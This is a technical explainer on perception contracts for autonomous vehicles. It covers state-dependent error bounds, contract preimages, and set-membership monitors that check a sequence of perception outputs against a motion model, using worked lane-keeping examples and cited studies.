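# Checking state-dependent perception error bounds without access to the true state

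## Perception contracts and the true state they refer to

A perception contract is a specification for the part of an autonomous system that turns sensor data into estimates of the physical world. For each physical state the system could be in, such as a car's position in its lane, the contract gives the set of estimates that this part may produce. Engineers use contracts to prove, before deployment, that a vehicle will stay safe even though it acts on imperfect estimates. The proof holds only while the estimates stay inside the allowed sets, so it would be useful to check this during operation. But the check requires the true physical state, and the vehicle has only estimates of it.

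### The control loop

Vehicles of this kind run in a loop. At each time step the vehicle is in a true state x: its position, heading, speed and whatever else matters for its motion. A camera or a LiDAR (a laser range sensor) produces raw data in that state. A perception module, usually one or more neural networks with conventional code around them, reduces the data to an output y, for example an estimate of the car's distance from the lane centre. A controller turns y into steering, throttle and braking, and these carry the vehicle to its next state. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, write one turn of the loop as

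xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, g(h(xₜ, e)))

where h stands for the sensor and the perception module together, e for environmental conditions such as fog or low sun, g for the controller and f for the vehicle's dynamics. Engineers can usually write down f and g. They cannot write down h, because no formal description exists of the images a camera will deliver in a given state. The perception error, which is the difference between y and the true value it estimates, therefore has no specification unless someone supplies one.

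In driving simulations, Miao and colleagues combined three road shapes, six weather settings and three controllers into 54 cruise-control scenarios. When the controllers received the true values, all 54 scenarios ended safely. When they received the outputs of YOLO and LaneNet, neural networks that detect vehicles and lane markings, 45 ended in a collision or with the car outside its lane. The nine safe runs were in clear weather. The researchers chose the other five weather settings to be extreme, so 45 in 54 does not estimate the failure rate in everyday driving, but only the perception differed between the two sets of runs.

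### Conformance and correctness

Designers can prove a controller safe under perfect perception by finding an invariant set R of safe states. Invariant means that from any state in R, the controller's command leads to a state in R, so a vehicle that starts in R stays there. A contract extends this argument to imperfect perception. It is a map M that assigns to each true state x a set M(x) of allowed perception outputs, and it needs two properties. Conformance means that for every x in R and every environment e in a stated range, the real module's output h(x, e) lies in M(x). Correctness means that for every x in R and every y in M(x), even one the real module never produces, the next state f(x, g(y)) lies in R.

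Safety follows by induction. If the vehicle is in R now, conformance puts the output in M(x), correctness puts the next state in R, and the same step applies again. Loosening the contract makes conformance easier but correctness harder to achieve. Any system conforms to a contract that allows every output, but such a contract proves nothing. A contract that allows only the exact true value is correct, but no real camera system conforms to it.

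*Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) points out an apparent circularity. Conformance has to hold in the states the vehicle will actually reach, but the proof is supposed to establish which states those are. The paper resolves this by building the contract on a very crude over-estimate of the reachable states, which is enough for the contract to then support a much tighter conclusion.

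Software can check correctness because it involves only f, g, R and M, all of which engineers have in explicit form. Conformance is harder to check. In *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems*, Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues (2023) observe that nobody can prove conformance formally because there is no specification of which images belong to which state. Testing on labelled images can only raise confidence in it, so there is a reason to keep checking once the vehicle is in use.

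Quanta Magazine's *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* likens a contract to what a driver might know about an imprecise speedometer. If the reading is never off by more than 5 miles per hour, the driver can avoid speeding by keeping it 5 below the limit. One number covers every speed in that comparison. Many contracts instead use a state-dependent bound: H(x) is the largest error allowed in state x, and M(x) contains every y with |y − x| ≤ H(x). (Where y estimates only part of the state, the x in this inequality stands for that part.)

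Suppose a car's lateral offset from the lane centre is x metres, and H(x) is 0.4 when |x| is at most 1 and 0.1 beyond that. The allowed outputs run from 0.1 to 0.9 at x = 0.5, but only from 1.2 to 1.4 at x = 1.3. If the car is at 1.3 and the module reports 0.95, the error of 0.35 violates the contract, although the same error would be within bounds at x = 0.5.

### Bounds derived from what the controller tolerates

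The error bounds in a contract can come from the controller. Astorga and colleagues accept an estimate in a given state if the controller, acting on it, still preserves the invariant, however far the estimate is from the true state. For lane keeping, this allows more error when the car is in the middle of the lane and pointing along the road than when it is near the edge or at an angle.

Their main case is a simulated electric car in a 4-metre lane, with LaneNet estimating the offset d from the centre line and the heading error ψ. The invariant uses V = √(d² + ψ²), a combined measure of how far the car is from driving straight along the centre. In its strict form, V must never increase from one step to the next. This is too strict near the centre line, where a tiny error can make a car slightly to the right of the line appear to be on the left, so that the controller steers it further right.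 They therefore also used a relaxed form, in which V may rise as long as it stays below a threshold. They divided the combinations of offset and heading into 40 regions. Every training image preserved the strict invariant in 22 of these regions and the relaxed one in 30. The tolerable error thus depends on the invariant chosen for the proof as well as on the controller.

Two programs alternate to find the contract for a region. A learner takes pairs of true and estimated values (24,144 across all regions in the lane-keeping case) and proposes a decision tree that accepts all the harmless pairs. A constraint solver then searches for a pair that the tree accepts and that breaks the invariant. If it finds one, the learner uses it as a counterexample and proposes another tree. If it finds none, the tree is a correct contract. The procedure succeeded in all 40 regions with the relaxed invariant,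 speeds between 2.5 and 3 metres per second, and trees that could use true and estimated values separately.

The authors print one of these trees, for offsets between 0.6 and 1.2 metres. Every comparison in it combines a true quantity with an estimated one, so the estimates alone are not enough to evaluate any branch. One branch, for instance, requires the true heading plus the estimated heading error to be below 0.132.

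### Bounds derived from measured errors

A contract can also start from the errors the perception module makes in practice. In *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025) record errors in simulated runs and compute a bound for each region of the state space, chosen so that errors there will rarely exceed it. They use conformal prediction, a statistical technique that uses past errors to bound the next one. It works for any error distribution, provided the new error comes from the same distribution as the past ones.

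The method divides the state space into regions S₁, S₂ and so on, and gives each region Sᵢ a share αᵢ of the total permitted failure probability α. Errors within a trajectory depend on each other, so the method treats each whole trajectory as one data point. The score of a calibration trajectory that passes through Sᵢ is its largest perception error in that region. The bound ηᵢ is a high quantile of these scores, the one at rank ⌈(N + 1)(1 − αᵢ)⌉ in increasing order, where N is the number of trajectories. With 1,500 trajectories, three regions and a total α of 5% split evenly, the rank is 1,476. If all 1,500 pass through the region, 24 of them have a maximum error there above the bound.

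A new trajectory exceeds ηᵢ somewhere in Sᵢ with probability at most αᵢ. By the union bound, the probability that it does so in at least one region is no more than the sum of the shares, which is α. Setting H(x) = ηᵢ for every x in Sᵢ then gives the guarantee

P(error at step k ≤ H(xₖ) for every step k of the trajectory) ≥ 1 − α.

Waite, Geng and colleagues (2025) gave every region an equal share in a simpler earlier version, *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems*. In the later version, Geng and colleagues also let a search algorithm choose the shares and the region boundaries together.

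The authors tested the bounds on 2,000 fresh trajectories for each of two systems, aiming for 95% of trajectories to have all their errors within the bound. In the simpler system, mountain car, an underpowered car has to gather momentum to climb a hill, and a neural network estimated its position from blurred images. Between 94.7% and 96.1% of trajectories stayed within the bound, depending on the number of regions and how the shares were split. For a tenth-scale racing car using LiDAR to take a corner, the range was 96.6% to 97.7%. The mountain-car shortfalls are no larger than chance would produce in a sample of that size. The authors attribute the racing car's excess over 95% to the union bound, which counts a trajectory more than once if it fails in several regions.

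The offline proof can use an H that depends on the state without knowing the actual state. Reachability analysis computes, step by step, a set containing every state the vehicle could be in, and applies to each part of that set the bound for the region where the part lies. For the mountain car, the state-dependent bound also made the computed sets narrower. With seven regions, their widths added up to 4.36 over 90 steps, compared with 5.51 for the best of the bounds that varied with time instead. However, the proof took more computation, because the analysis has to follow each possibility separately when a set straddles several regions. The seven-region proof took 256 hours, compared with about 48.

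Recent work on controller design also relies on bounds of this kind. *VISION-SLS* (2026), which computes a trajectory and a robust controller together, calibrates a state-dependent error bound from data. It reached 100% safety on a small racing-car task, compared with 93% for an earlier method. Its safety guarantee depends on the error bound being valid.

### What a violation means

If M is derived from the controller's tolerance, the safety proof does not guarantee that the next state stays in the invariant set when an output falls outside M(x). The vehicle may still stay there. A correct contract must exclude every intolerable estimate, and a simple decision tree can rarely separate these exactly from the tolerable ones, so the contract will usually exclude some harmless estimates too.

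If H comes from measured errors, a violation means that the error is larger than would be likely given the calibration data for that region. It does not show whether the controller can tolerate the error, because the reachability analysis covers only errors up to H. Suppose that the 0.1 in the lane example is a measured bound, and that the controller would tolerate an error of 0.25 at an offset of 1.3 metres. An output that is off by 0.15 then violates the contract without causing danger, while one that is off by 0.35 may well lead the controller to steer the car out of its lane.

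A bound with 95% trajectory-wide coverage allows up to 5% of trajectories to contain an error above the bound, even when the camera, the software and the weather are the same as during calibration. In the mountain-car tests, coverage was 94.7%, so 106 of 2,000 trajectories contained at least one violation. The guarantee does not limit how many steps of such a trajectory violate the bound. Even a monitor with exact access to x could interrupt one run in twenty of a healthy system if it raised an alarm at every violation.

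Some contracts permit far more than that. Li and colleagues fitted theirs to the errors of a vision-based aircraft landing system, and they count conformance per output instead of per trajectory. Even after they narrowed the range of lighting conditions, the contract covered 92.4% of the sampled outputs. (With about 40,000 samples, a standard inequality gives 99.9% confidence that the true rate for outputs sampled the same way is at most about one percentage point lower.) For a drone flying through a series of gates, the figure was 72.4%. In 30 simulated landings, about 410 of roughly 30,000 outputs fell outside the contract, an average of about 14 per landing. All 30 landings met the safety requirement, although one left the set of states computed in the proof. With a contract like this, isolated violations are routine, and only a marked rise in their frequency would be a reason for concern.

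### Inserting the output for the state

Evaluating the contract requires the true state x, but in operation the vehicle has only the perception output y. Substituting y for x throughout the contract makes the check useless. The computed error |y − y| is always zero, which is within any bound, so every output passes.

A less obvious form of the mistake replaces x only when looking up the bound. Suppose that some other source had supplied the size of the error, so that only the choice between 0.4 and 0.1 remained. In the lane example the results would look like this:

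| True offset x | Output y | Error | H(x) | Correct verdict | H(y) | Verdict with y in the lookup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.4 | contract holds | 0.4 | pass |
| 1.3 | 1.45 | 0.15 | 0.1 | violation | 0.1 | fail |
| 0.8 | 1.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | contract holds | 0.1 | fail |
| 1.3 | 0.95 | 0.35 | 0.1 | violation | 0.4 | pass |

The verdicts can differ only where x and y lie on opposite sides of the 1-metre boundary. With the car at 0.8 and an output of 1.1, the check raises a false alarm. With the car at 1.3 and an output of 0.95, the check passes an output it should have caught, because the error moves the lookup into the more lenient region. This happens near the edge of the lane, where the least error is allowed.

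Trusting the lookup only when y is well away from the boundary does not avoid this problem, because the distance needed depends on how large the error can be, which is what the check was supposed to establish. A constant bound would remove the lookup problem, but the error itself still could not be computed without x.

### Checking a contract where the true state is available

Astorga and colleagues compare the true state in their theory to a ghost variable, which in program verification is a variable that appears in the specification and the proof but that the running program never uses. The perception module receives an image and produces an estimate, without access to the true value. Astorga and colleagues therefore restrict monitoring to special environments where someone can measure or infer the true values, such as a site with enough position sensors to track the car.

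They evaluated the contracts in simulation, where the software that draws the road also has the car's exact position. They recorded 800 lane-keeping runs of 20 seconds, each with at least 400 pairs of true and estimated values, and 400 runs of 10 seconds with a farm robot that drives between rows of crops. For each pair, they checked directly whether the estimate preserved the invariant and compared the answer with the contract's result. Under the relaxed invariant, the two agreed on about 99.9% of lane-keeping pairs in the regions where all the training images had been harmless. In the other regions, they agreed on 79.6% or 88.6%, depending on which quantities the decision tree could use, and under the strict invariant the lowest figure was 53.6%. The contracts therefore give a fair number of wrong results in the difficult regions, even with the true state supplied. Evaluating a contract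 took 0.003 seconds on average, which the authors consider fast enough for online monitoring, but this excludes the time needed to obtain the true value.

If the true state were available, one could also monitor the invariant directly and do without the contract. The paper's argument against this uses an image in which the car is in the rightmost of three lanes, angled towards the middle one, and LaneNet detects only two lanes. The resulting command still preserves the invariant at low speed, so a monitor of the invariant alone would accept the frame, but the same mistake violates the invariant at higher speed. A correct contract has to hold for every speed in its range, so it excludes the estimate even when the car is moving slowly.

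In *Leveraging Contracts for Failure Monitoring and Identification in Automated Driving Systems*, Goyal, Griggio and Tonetta applied contract monitoring to an existing driving agent, InterFuser, on a simulated highway in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. Their handwritten perception contract limits the error in other cars' positions along the road to 2 metres and also sets conditions on their lateral position and on which cars are ahead. The agent violated this contract in 169 of 288 runs, and 62 runs ended in a crash, so at least 107 runs contained a violation but no crash. One violation anywhere in a run was enough to count, and runs without a crash lasted at least 30 seconds. Perception violations occurred in 58 of the 62 dangerous stretches immediately before a crash. The control component violated its own contract in 52 of those stretches, so perception was seldom the only thing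 at fault.

All of these checks read the true state x from the simulator. On an ordinary road x is unavailable, so Miao and colleagues conclude that a contract in its original form is useless for monitoring there. They instead use its preimage, the set of true states in which the contract would allow the module's latest output.

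## Inverting the contract to find the possible states

For an output y, the preimage of a contract M consists of every true state whose allowed outputs include y:

M⁻¹(y) = {x : y ∈ M(x)}

If the perception module conforms to the contract, the preimage M⁻¹(y) contains the true state. Suppose the vehicle's state x is in R, the environment e is within the stated range, and the module outputs y = h(x, e). Conformance means that y ∈ M(x), which is equivalent to x ∈ M⁻¹(y) by the definition of the preimage.

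The contract in the lane example allows an error of 0.4 metres when the car is within 1 metre of the centre and 0.1 metres beyond that. One can find a preimage by treating the two zones separately. For an output of 0.95, the inner zone contributes the offsets from 0.55 to 1 and the outer zone those from 1 to 1.05, so the preimage is [0.55, 1.05]. For an output of 1.3, the preimage is two separate intervals, [0.9, 1.0] and [1.2, 1.4]. A car at 1.1 could not have produced this output under the contract, because the error would be 0.2. A car at 0.95 could have, although it is further from the reported value, because the inner zone allows the larger error. A program that stores only one interval per output must also include the gap, which is safe but less precise.

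In the violation from the earlier table, the car is at 1.3 and the module reports 0.95. The preimage [0.55, 1.05] does not contain the true offset. A controller that relied on it would treat the car as at least 25 centimetres closer to the lane centre than it is. The set does not reveal the violation, because a car at 0.8 with a permitted error of 0.15 would produce the same set.

### What a single preimage can reveal

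By definition, x ∈ M⁻¹(y) exactly when y ∈ M(x). Checking whether the true state x lies in the preimage is therefore the same as checking whether the contract holds, and it requires knowing x. The proof that the preimage contains the true state does not help, because it assumes that the contract holds, which is what a monitor is supposed to check.

Without x, an output y still provides evidence if M⁻¹(y) and R have no state in common. Both sets contain the true state when the module conforms, the vehicle is in R, and the environment is within range, so at least one of these assumptions must be false. Suppose R consists of all offsets up to 1.5 metres on either side. An output of 1.7 has the preimage [1.6, 1.8], so either the error is too large or the car has already left R.

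When the contract bounds the error, an output rarely raises an alarm. An output y would have zero error if the true state were y, so y always belongs to its own preimage. Any output that is an admissible state therefore passes. In the example, only outputs above 1.6 or below −1.6 raise an alarm, and a simple range check would catch the same ones. With the car at 1.3, the module could report −1.6, an error of 2.9 metres, without raising an alarm. Other kinds of contract may forbid some outputs in every state, and those outputs would also raise an alarm.

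### Acting on the riskiest possible state

Miao and colleagues use the preimage to choose safer commands by inserting a correction step between the perception module and the controller. This step finds the states that could have produced the module's output, drops those outside R and selects the riskiest of the rest. It then sends the controller the output that a perfect perception module would give in that state. If the car ahead could be 8 to 14 metres away, for instance, the controller acts as if it were 8 metres away.

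A risk function J ranks the states by assigning a number to each. It must meet a strong condition. Whenever J(x₁) ≥ J(x₂), every command that keeps the vehicle in R from x₁ must also keep it in R from x₂. With such a function, the corrected system provably never leaves R. Let x be the true state and x̂ the selected candidate. Conformance guarantees that x is among the candidates, so J(x̂) ≥ J(x). The controller is safe under perfect perception, so its command for x̂ would keep a vehicle at x̂ in R. By the condition on J, the same command keeps the actual vehicle in R.

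The argument uses conformance only to show that the selected state is at least as risky as the true one. It would still hold if the set lacked the true state but contained another admissible state at least as risky.

The condition on J is hard to meet. The paper's introductory example is J = |d|, where d is the offset from the lane centre. Under this function, a car 1.5 metres left of the centre has the same risk as one 1.5 metres right of it, so every command that is safe for one would have to be safe for the other. But a sharp right turn that brings the first car back could take the second out of its lane. In practice, the candidate states for a single output will often lie on the same side of the centre, so the problem arises less often.

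The experiments use a more elaborate function based on the distance to the lane boundary, the gap to the car ahead and the heading. It divides a weight by the distance to danger for each and takes the largest result. This still puts different dangers on one scale. A car about to hit the one ahead needs to brake, but a car about to leave its lane needs to steer, so a command that is safe in the riskier state may be wrong in the other. The authors chose the weights by trial and error to satisfy the condition, but they do not prove that the function satisfies it.

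They trained a Bayesian neural network to predict the true state from the output, rather than computing the preimage from a contract, which they describe as a complex task. The network's weights are probability distributions, so each query draws new weights and gives a different prediction. The predictions from N queries form the set that stands in for M⁻¹(y). In this experiment, conformance therefore means only that the true state lies in the predicted set.

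The data came from three hours of simulated driving with a safe controller, in 20 weather settings and on three road shapes. They include about 5,000 pairs of true states and outputs, with 80% used for training and the rest for validation. A safe controller seldom takes the car to the edge of its lane, so the data probably include few examples from the states where a wrong set would do the most harm.

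### Results of the driving experiment

Miao and colleagues report that the correction made 33 of the 45 unsafe driving scenarios safe (73%) and kept the nine already safe scenarios safe. The 33 recovered runs took an average of 2.8% longer than runs with perfect perception (range 1.0% to 5.2%), so the correction did not achieve safety by simply stopping the car.

Each of the three steering controllers started with 15 unsafe scenarios. Of the 12 failures that remained, nine occurred with pure pursuit, which steers towards a point further along the path, and three with the Stanley controller, which steers according to heading and offset. None occurred with the third, a simpler geometric controller. All three controllers used the same perception networks and learned preimage, so how well the correction worked depended heavily on the controller.

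According to the logs, the true state was outside the predicted set at some point in each of the 12 failures, and the paper concludes that non-conformance was the cause. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because such misses were common. On test data from scenarios that the network had not seen in training, the predicted set contained the true state 91.2% of the time. If the steps of a run were independent, the chance of 50 steps without a miss would be 0.912⁵⁰, or about 1%. Successive camera images resemble each other, so misses tend to cluster and the real chance is probably higher. Even so, many of the 33 recovered runs probably contained misses too. It would be more informative to know how often the selected state was less risky than the true one, because the safety argument fails only in that case.

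The same calculation shows why a coverage rate per output guarantees little about a whole run. To ensure 95% coverage over 50 dependent steps with the union bound, each step needs 99.9% coverage. Geng and colleagues point out that bounds built this way become too wide to be practical as runs get longer, so their method calibrates on whole trajectories.

Another weakness is that the predicted set is a finite sample of N points, and the paper does not specify N. The true state will almost never exactly match one of these points, so the 91.2% is presumably the share of true states that lie within the range the points span. The correction, however, selects one of the points. If the network assigns a probability of 2% to states at least as risky as the true one, the probability that 50 independent samples include none of those states is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%.

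Lew, Janson and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple and Efficient Sampling-based Algorithm for General Reachability Analysis*, study a related problem: estimating all the possible outputs of a function from a sample of its inputs. The convex hull of the sampled outputs, which is the smallest convex shape that contains them, can leave out part of the true set. To obtain a guarantee, they enlarge the hull by a margin ε. They also need a known limit L on how fast the function changes, and a probability of at least Λ that a sample falls within ε/(2L) of any given point on the boundary of the input set. If the boundary of the output set comes from the boundary of the input set, the enlarged hull of M samples then fails to cover the true set with probability at most

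D(1 − Λ)ᴹ

where D is the number of balls of radius ε/(2L) needed to cover the input boundary. Miao and colleagues' set has no such margin. More samples would not solve the problem either, because they would only describe the network's predictions more precisely, and those predictions can themselves exclude the true state.

### Inverse perception contracts

Earlier work also based the uncertainty on the output. *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Dean, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) looks for a command that is safe in every state consistent with the current estimate. This avoids ranking states by risk, but such a command may not exist. *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2021) assumes that the unknown error lies in a set E(y) that depends on the measurement y, so a vehicle can look up the set during operation. E(y)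 has to cover the errors in all the states that could produce y, including those where the error is large, which makes it different from inserting y into a bound H(x) meant for true states.

In *Learning Certifiably Robust Controllers Using Fragile Perception*, Sun, Musavi and colleagues (2022) learn such sets from data with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts a distribution of errors for each output. A perception module can produce the same output in two different states, so the output alone may not determine the state. If the two states are very different, the search for a safe controller may fail. Their program then lists the outputs responsible so that engineers can improve the module.

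Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023), in *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, tested the approach on a real quadcopter, a drone with four rotors, that had to land on a pad. The drone's own state s came from a motion-capture system in the room, and the pad's position p was unknown to it. A program estimated this position from camera images of a marker on the pad. An inverse perception contract is a map A that takes s and the program's output y and returns a set A(s, y) intended to contain p. Its error is the probability that it does not,

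P(p ∉ A(s, y))

for values of s, p and y drawn from their joint distribution.

The sets are ellipsoids. A small neural network outputs three numbers for the centre c and nine for a matrix C that determines the shape, and a position p lies inside if ‖C(p − c)‖ ≤ 1. One part of the training loss penalises ellipsoids that leave the true position outside or only just inside. Another part penalises volume, because otherwise the network could nearly eliminate its error by returning an ellipsoid as large as the room. For the training data, the researchers measured the pad's position and recorded 5,000 samples while the drone flew along preset paths.

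Most of the perception error came from timing, as the camera and the motion-capture system were not synchronised. The researchers could increase the delay by enlarging the camera's buffer, which let them test the trained network under conditions it had not seen:

| Camera buffer size | Share of measurements with the pad outside the ellipsoid |
|---|---|
| 1 (as in training) | 0.19% |
| 2 | 0.93% |
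| 3 | 2.05% |
| 4 | 4.07% |
| 5 | 11.05% |

The 0.19% is based on very few misses. The paper reports around 300 measurements per test, but a single miss in 300 would be 0.33%, so the test must have used more measurements than that. The rise to 11% is more important for monitoring. The network does not take the buffer size as an input, so it returns the same ellipsoid for the same s and y however long the delay is. A system that monitored only the size of the ellipsoids could miss the loss of coverage.

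The paper also gives a theoretical limit on the error. With probability at least 1 − 2exp(−2Nε²), the error is no more than the average training loss, capped at 1 for each sample, plus

(12/α) L √(k/N) + ε

Here N is the number of samples, k the number of network parameters, α a setting of the loss function, and L a limit on how fast ‖C(p − c)‖ changes with the parameters. A network of the size described has about 10,900 parameters, so with 5,000 samples the first term is about 17.7 L/α. Unless L/α is below about 0.056, the theorem's bound on the probability exceeds 1 and is uninformative. The theorem also assumes independent samples, but successive measurements along a flight path are related. The case for the learned sets therefore depends on the tests.

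To land safely, the drone had to switch off its motors inside a box 10 centimetres wide, 10 long and 5 high around the pad's position. If the ellipsoid fit in a box of that size, the drone landed at the ellipsoid's centre. Otherwise it flew closer, stopping at the surface of the ellipsoid, and measured again. It landed safely in all ten runs, each with the pad in a different random position. With a tiny ellipsoid around the program's estimate instead of the learned one, the drone missed the box in nine of ten runs. Computing an ellipsoid took about 3 milliseconds on the drone's small onboard computer.

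The comparison shows a large benefit, but ten successes are still compatible with a failure rate of up to 26% at 95% confidence. The measured error rate is an average over all ellipsoids, while the drone lands only when the ellipsoid is small. If the network is overconfident in some situations, those situations will be overrepresented among the landings.

Learned uncertainty estimates often lose coverage outside their training conditions. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) tested 12 methods on seven engineering datasets, with intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time. On data similar to the training data, the conformal methods achieved coverage of at least 94.6% on every dataset. On harder cases, such as a type of engine fault absent from the training data or temperatures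 above the training range, average coverage fell to between 40% and 75% for the 11 methods that always return an interval. The remaining method can decline to answer, and did so for 85% of the points on average. None of the datasets involves camera-based driving, but the methods include Bayesian ones and quantile regression, which Miao and colleagues mention as an alternative that would have the same conformance problem as theirs.

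### Preimages computed from camera geometry

If the shape of a visible object is known, geometry determines which images a camera can take of it from each pose (position and orientation). Ladner, Shoukry and Althoff (2026), in *Perception with Guarantees*, use this to compute a preimage, a set of poses that must contain the true one if their assumptions hold. In advance, they divide the possible poses into boxes and compute all the pixels the object could occupy from the poses in each box. When an image arrives, they discard the boxes that cannot account for it and use the positions of the object's corners to narrow down the rest. Every approximation errs on the side of including too many poses.

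The computed set contained the true pose for all 100 simulated images of runway markings and all 138 real images of a road sign. For the real images, the set covered an average of 5.5% of the range of poses considered, or 1.2% after the researchers removed some of the noise. The calculation took an average of 2 to 3.5 seconds per image, which is too slow for most steering decisions, though the researchers expect a faster implementation to be possible.

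This method avoids the circularity because it works from the image itself and does not assume that a neural network conforms to a contract. It does assume that the object is clearly visible and has the expected shape, that no other object appears in the image, and that the number of noisy pixels stays below a limit, set empirically at 1% for the real images. If the procedure discards every box, one of these assumptions is false or the camera is outside the range of poses considered. But fog or an altered sign could produce an image that fits a wrong pose, and the set would then be wrong but not empty.

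Some images are ambiguous even when all the assumptions hold. In *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models*, Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry (2026) train neural networks to estimate poses with a certified error bound. Their guarantee applies only where all poses that produce the same image lie within a set distance of each other, so they exclude orientations in which a symmetrical object looks the same from distant poses. The lane example contains a simple case of this problem, since an output of 1.3 is consistent with two separate intervals. Earlier observations can help decide between such candidates, and Ladner and colleagues suggest using their sets in an observer that updates the possible states with each new image.

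## Testing a sequence of outputs against the motion model

A car cannot jump from one side of its lane to the other between two camera images. A motion model combines the equations for the vehicle's movement with a limit on disturbances such as wind to determine which states the vehicle can reach in one step. A monitor can use this model to link the preimages of successive outputs and detect sequences that are impossible under the contract, even though each output would pass on its own.

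### The set-membership test

The monitor keeps a set of possible states and updates it with every output:

1. Begin with a start set X₀ that contains every state the vehicle could be in, and keep only the states that also lie in the preimage of the first output.
2. Replace the set with all the states that the vehicle could reach from it in one step.
3. Keep only the states that lie in the preimage of the new output.
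4. If no state remains, raise an alarm. Otherwise return to step 2.

If F(X) stands for the states reachable from X in one step, the update is

Xₜ = F(Xₜ₋₁) ∩ M⁻¹(yₜ).

Control engineers call this procedure a set-membership filter. The Kalman filter is the standard method for estimating a state from noisy measurements, and Cong, Wang and Zhou (2022), in *Stability of Linear Set-Membership Filters*, describe the set-membership filter as its counterpart for cases where engineers know the limits of the noise but not its probabilities. In their paper, measurement errors have the same range in every state. *Rethinking the Mathematical Framework and Optimality of Set-Membership Filtering* (2020) allows the range to depend on the state, as a state-dependent bound requires, and proves that using this dependence never produces a larger set than ignoring it.

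In the lane example, suppose the car can move at most 0.1 metres sideways per step and the start set is R, the offsets up to 1.5 metres on either side. An output of 0.95 narrows the possible offsets to [0.55, 1.05], and one step of movement widens this interval to [0.45, 1.15]. If the next output is 1.6, its preimage is [1.5, 1.7], which does not overlap the predicted interval, so the monitor raises an alarm. Without the motion model, the monitor would have accepted 1.6, because an offset of 1.5 lies in both R and the preimage.

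If the next output is 1.3 instead, its preimage contains two intervals, but only [0.9, 1.0] overlaps the prediction, so the motion model rules out the other.

### What an empty set proves

The test assumes that the vehicle starts in X₀, every movement obeys the motion model, and every output satisfies the contract. If all three assumptions hold, the set contains the true state at every step, by the same kind of induction as in the safety proof. An empty set therefore proves that at least one assumption failed, but it does not show which one or when.

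Several different movements of the car could have produced the outputs 0.95 and 1.6. The car may have moved from 0.95 to 1.0, in which case the output of 1.6 was wrong by 0.6 metres. It may have moved from 1.45 to 1.5, in which case 1.6 was within the bound and the earlier output of 0.95 violated it. Or it may have skidded from 1.05 to 1.5, in which case both outputs satisfied the contract and the motion model was wrong.

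A wrong start set can also cause an alarm by itself. In an example from Cong and colleagues, the true state starts somewhere in [−1, 1], but the designer assumes [0, 2]. The measurement is the state plus an error between 0 and 1. A measurement of −1 implies a state between −2 and −1, which the assumed start set excludes, so the set is immediately empty and stays empty because there is nothing left to predict from. In a Kalman filter, the effect of a poor initial guess gradually fades under mild conditions. Cong and colleagues construct a set-membership filter that avoids this dependence on the start set. A simpler precaution is to choose a large start set, although the monitor then detects less in the first few steps.

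*A Compositional Approach to Diagnosing Faults in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) distinguishes detecting a fault from isolating it (finding its location). The set-membership test only detects faults. *Reconciling Consistency-Based Diagnosis with Actual-Causality-Based Explanations* (2026) describes a formal way to list the candidate locations. A diagnosis is a set of components that, if assumed faulty, make the model consistent with the observations again. A fault in either output or in the motion model would explain the inconsistency between the outputs 0.95 and 1.6, so there are at least three diagnoses, and the outputs give no reason to prefer one.

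The diagnosis an engineer accepts depends on which premises they trust. In *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, Mitsch and Platzer (2018) use a closely related test to check whether the physical system follows the motion model. They assume that the sensors stay within their error limits, so an alarm means that the system has departed from the model. Checking a perception contract requires trusting the motion model instead.

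Communication faults can also explain why a sequence of outputs doesn't fit the motion model. If an output is lost undetected on its way to the monitor, two steps of movement look like one. In *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification*, Ferguson, Logan and Standefer (2026) develop a logic for determining which properties a monitor can still check reliably when messages are lost, repeated, reordered or corrupted.

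### Late alarms

The alarm can come well after the violation, and at a moment when the output is correct. In the following run, only the output in step 1 violates the contract:

| Step | True offset | Output | Error | States the monitor considers possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.35 | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.55 to 1.05 |
| 2 | 1.35 | 1.30 | 0.05 | 0.9 to 1.0 |
| 3 | 1.35 | 1.30 | 0.05 | 0.9 to 1.0 |
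| 4 | 1.35 | 1.30 | 0.05 | 0.9 to 1.0 |
| 5 | 1.45 | 1.45 | 0 | none (alarm) |

After step 1, the set no longer contains the true offset. The good outputs that follow do not correct it, because an output of 1.3 is also consistent with a car at 0.95. If the car had stayed at 1.35 and the module had kept reporting 1.3, the set would have remained wrong indefinitely without triggering an alarm. A controller that relied on the set would have used a position at least 35 centimetres too close to the lane centre.

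The test is better suited to a bound that covers whole trajectories than to a contract that tolerates routine violations. Outputs in the aircraft-landing study violated their contract so often that the monitor's set of possible states could exclude the true state early in most landings. If a bound instead holds throughout 95% of trajectories, and the motion model and start set are correct, the monitor raises an alarm in at most 5% of trajectories, because an alarm can then occur only after a violation.

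### Why the monitor keeps a history

A simpler monitor would compare only the two latest outputs. Mitsch and Platzer show that it can miss gradual drift, using the example of an aircraft that has to avoid another one flying at a constant but unknown speed. The sensor's error is at most Δ = 0.1, so two correct measurements of the same speed differ by at most 0.2, and the monitor accepts any change up to that size. In the example, the true speed starts at 0.5 and then drifts for two steps without an alarm. The monitor raises an alarm only at the next step, when a single change exceeds 0.2.

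According to Mitsch and Platzer, this drift can accumulate to as much as 2Δ(n + 1) from the model's prediction even when n successive pairs all pass. After ten steps, this is 2.2, more than four times the speed in the example. Their better monitor carries the upper and lower limits for the true value forward from one step to the next. Measurements of 0.5, 0.65 and 0.8 would pass the pairwise check, but the first requires a speed between 0.4 and 0.6 and the last requires one between 0.7 and 0.9, so no constant speed fits both.

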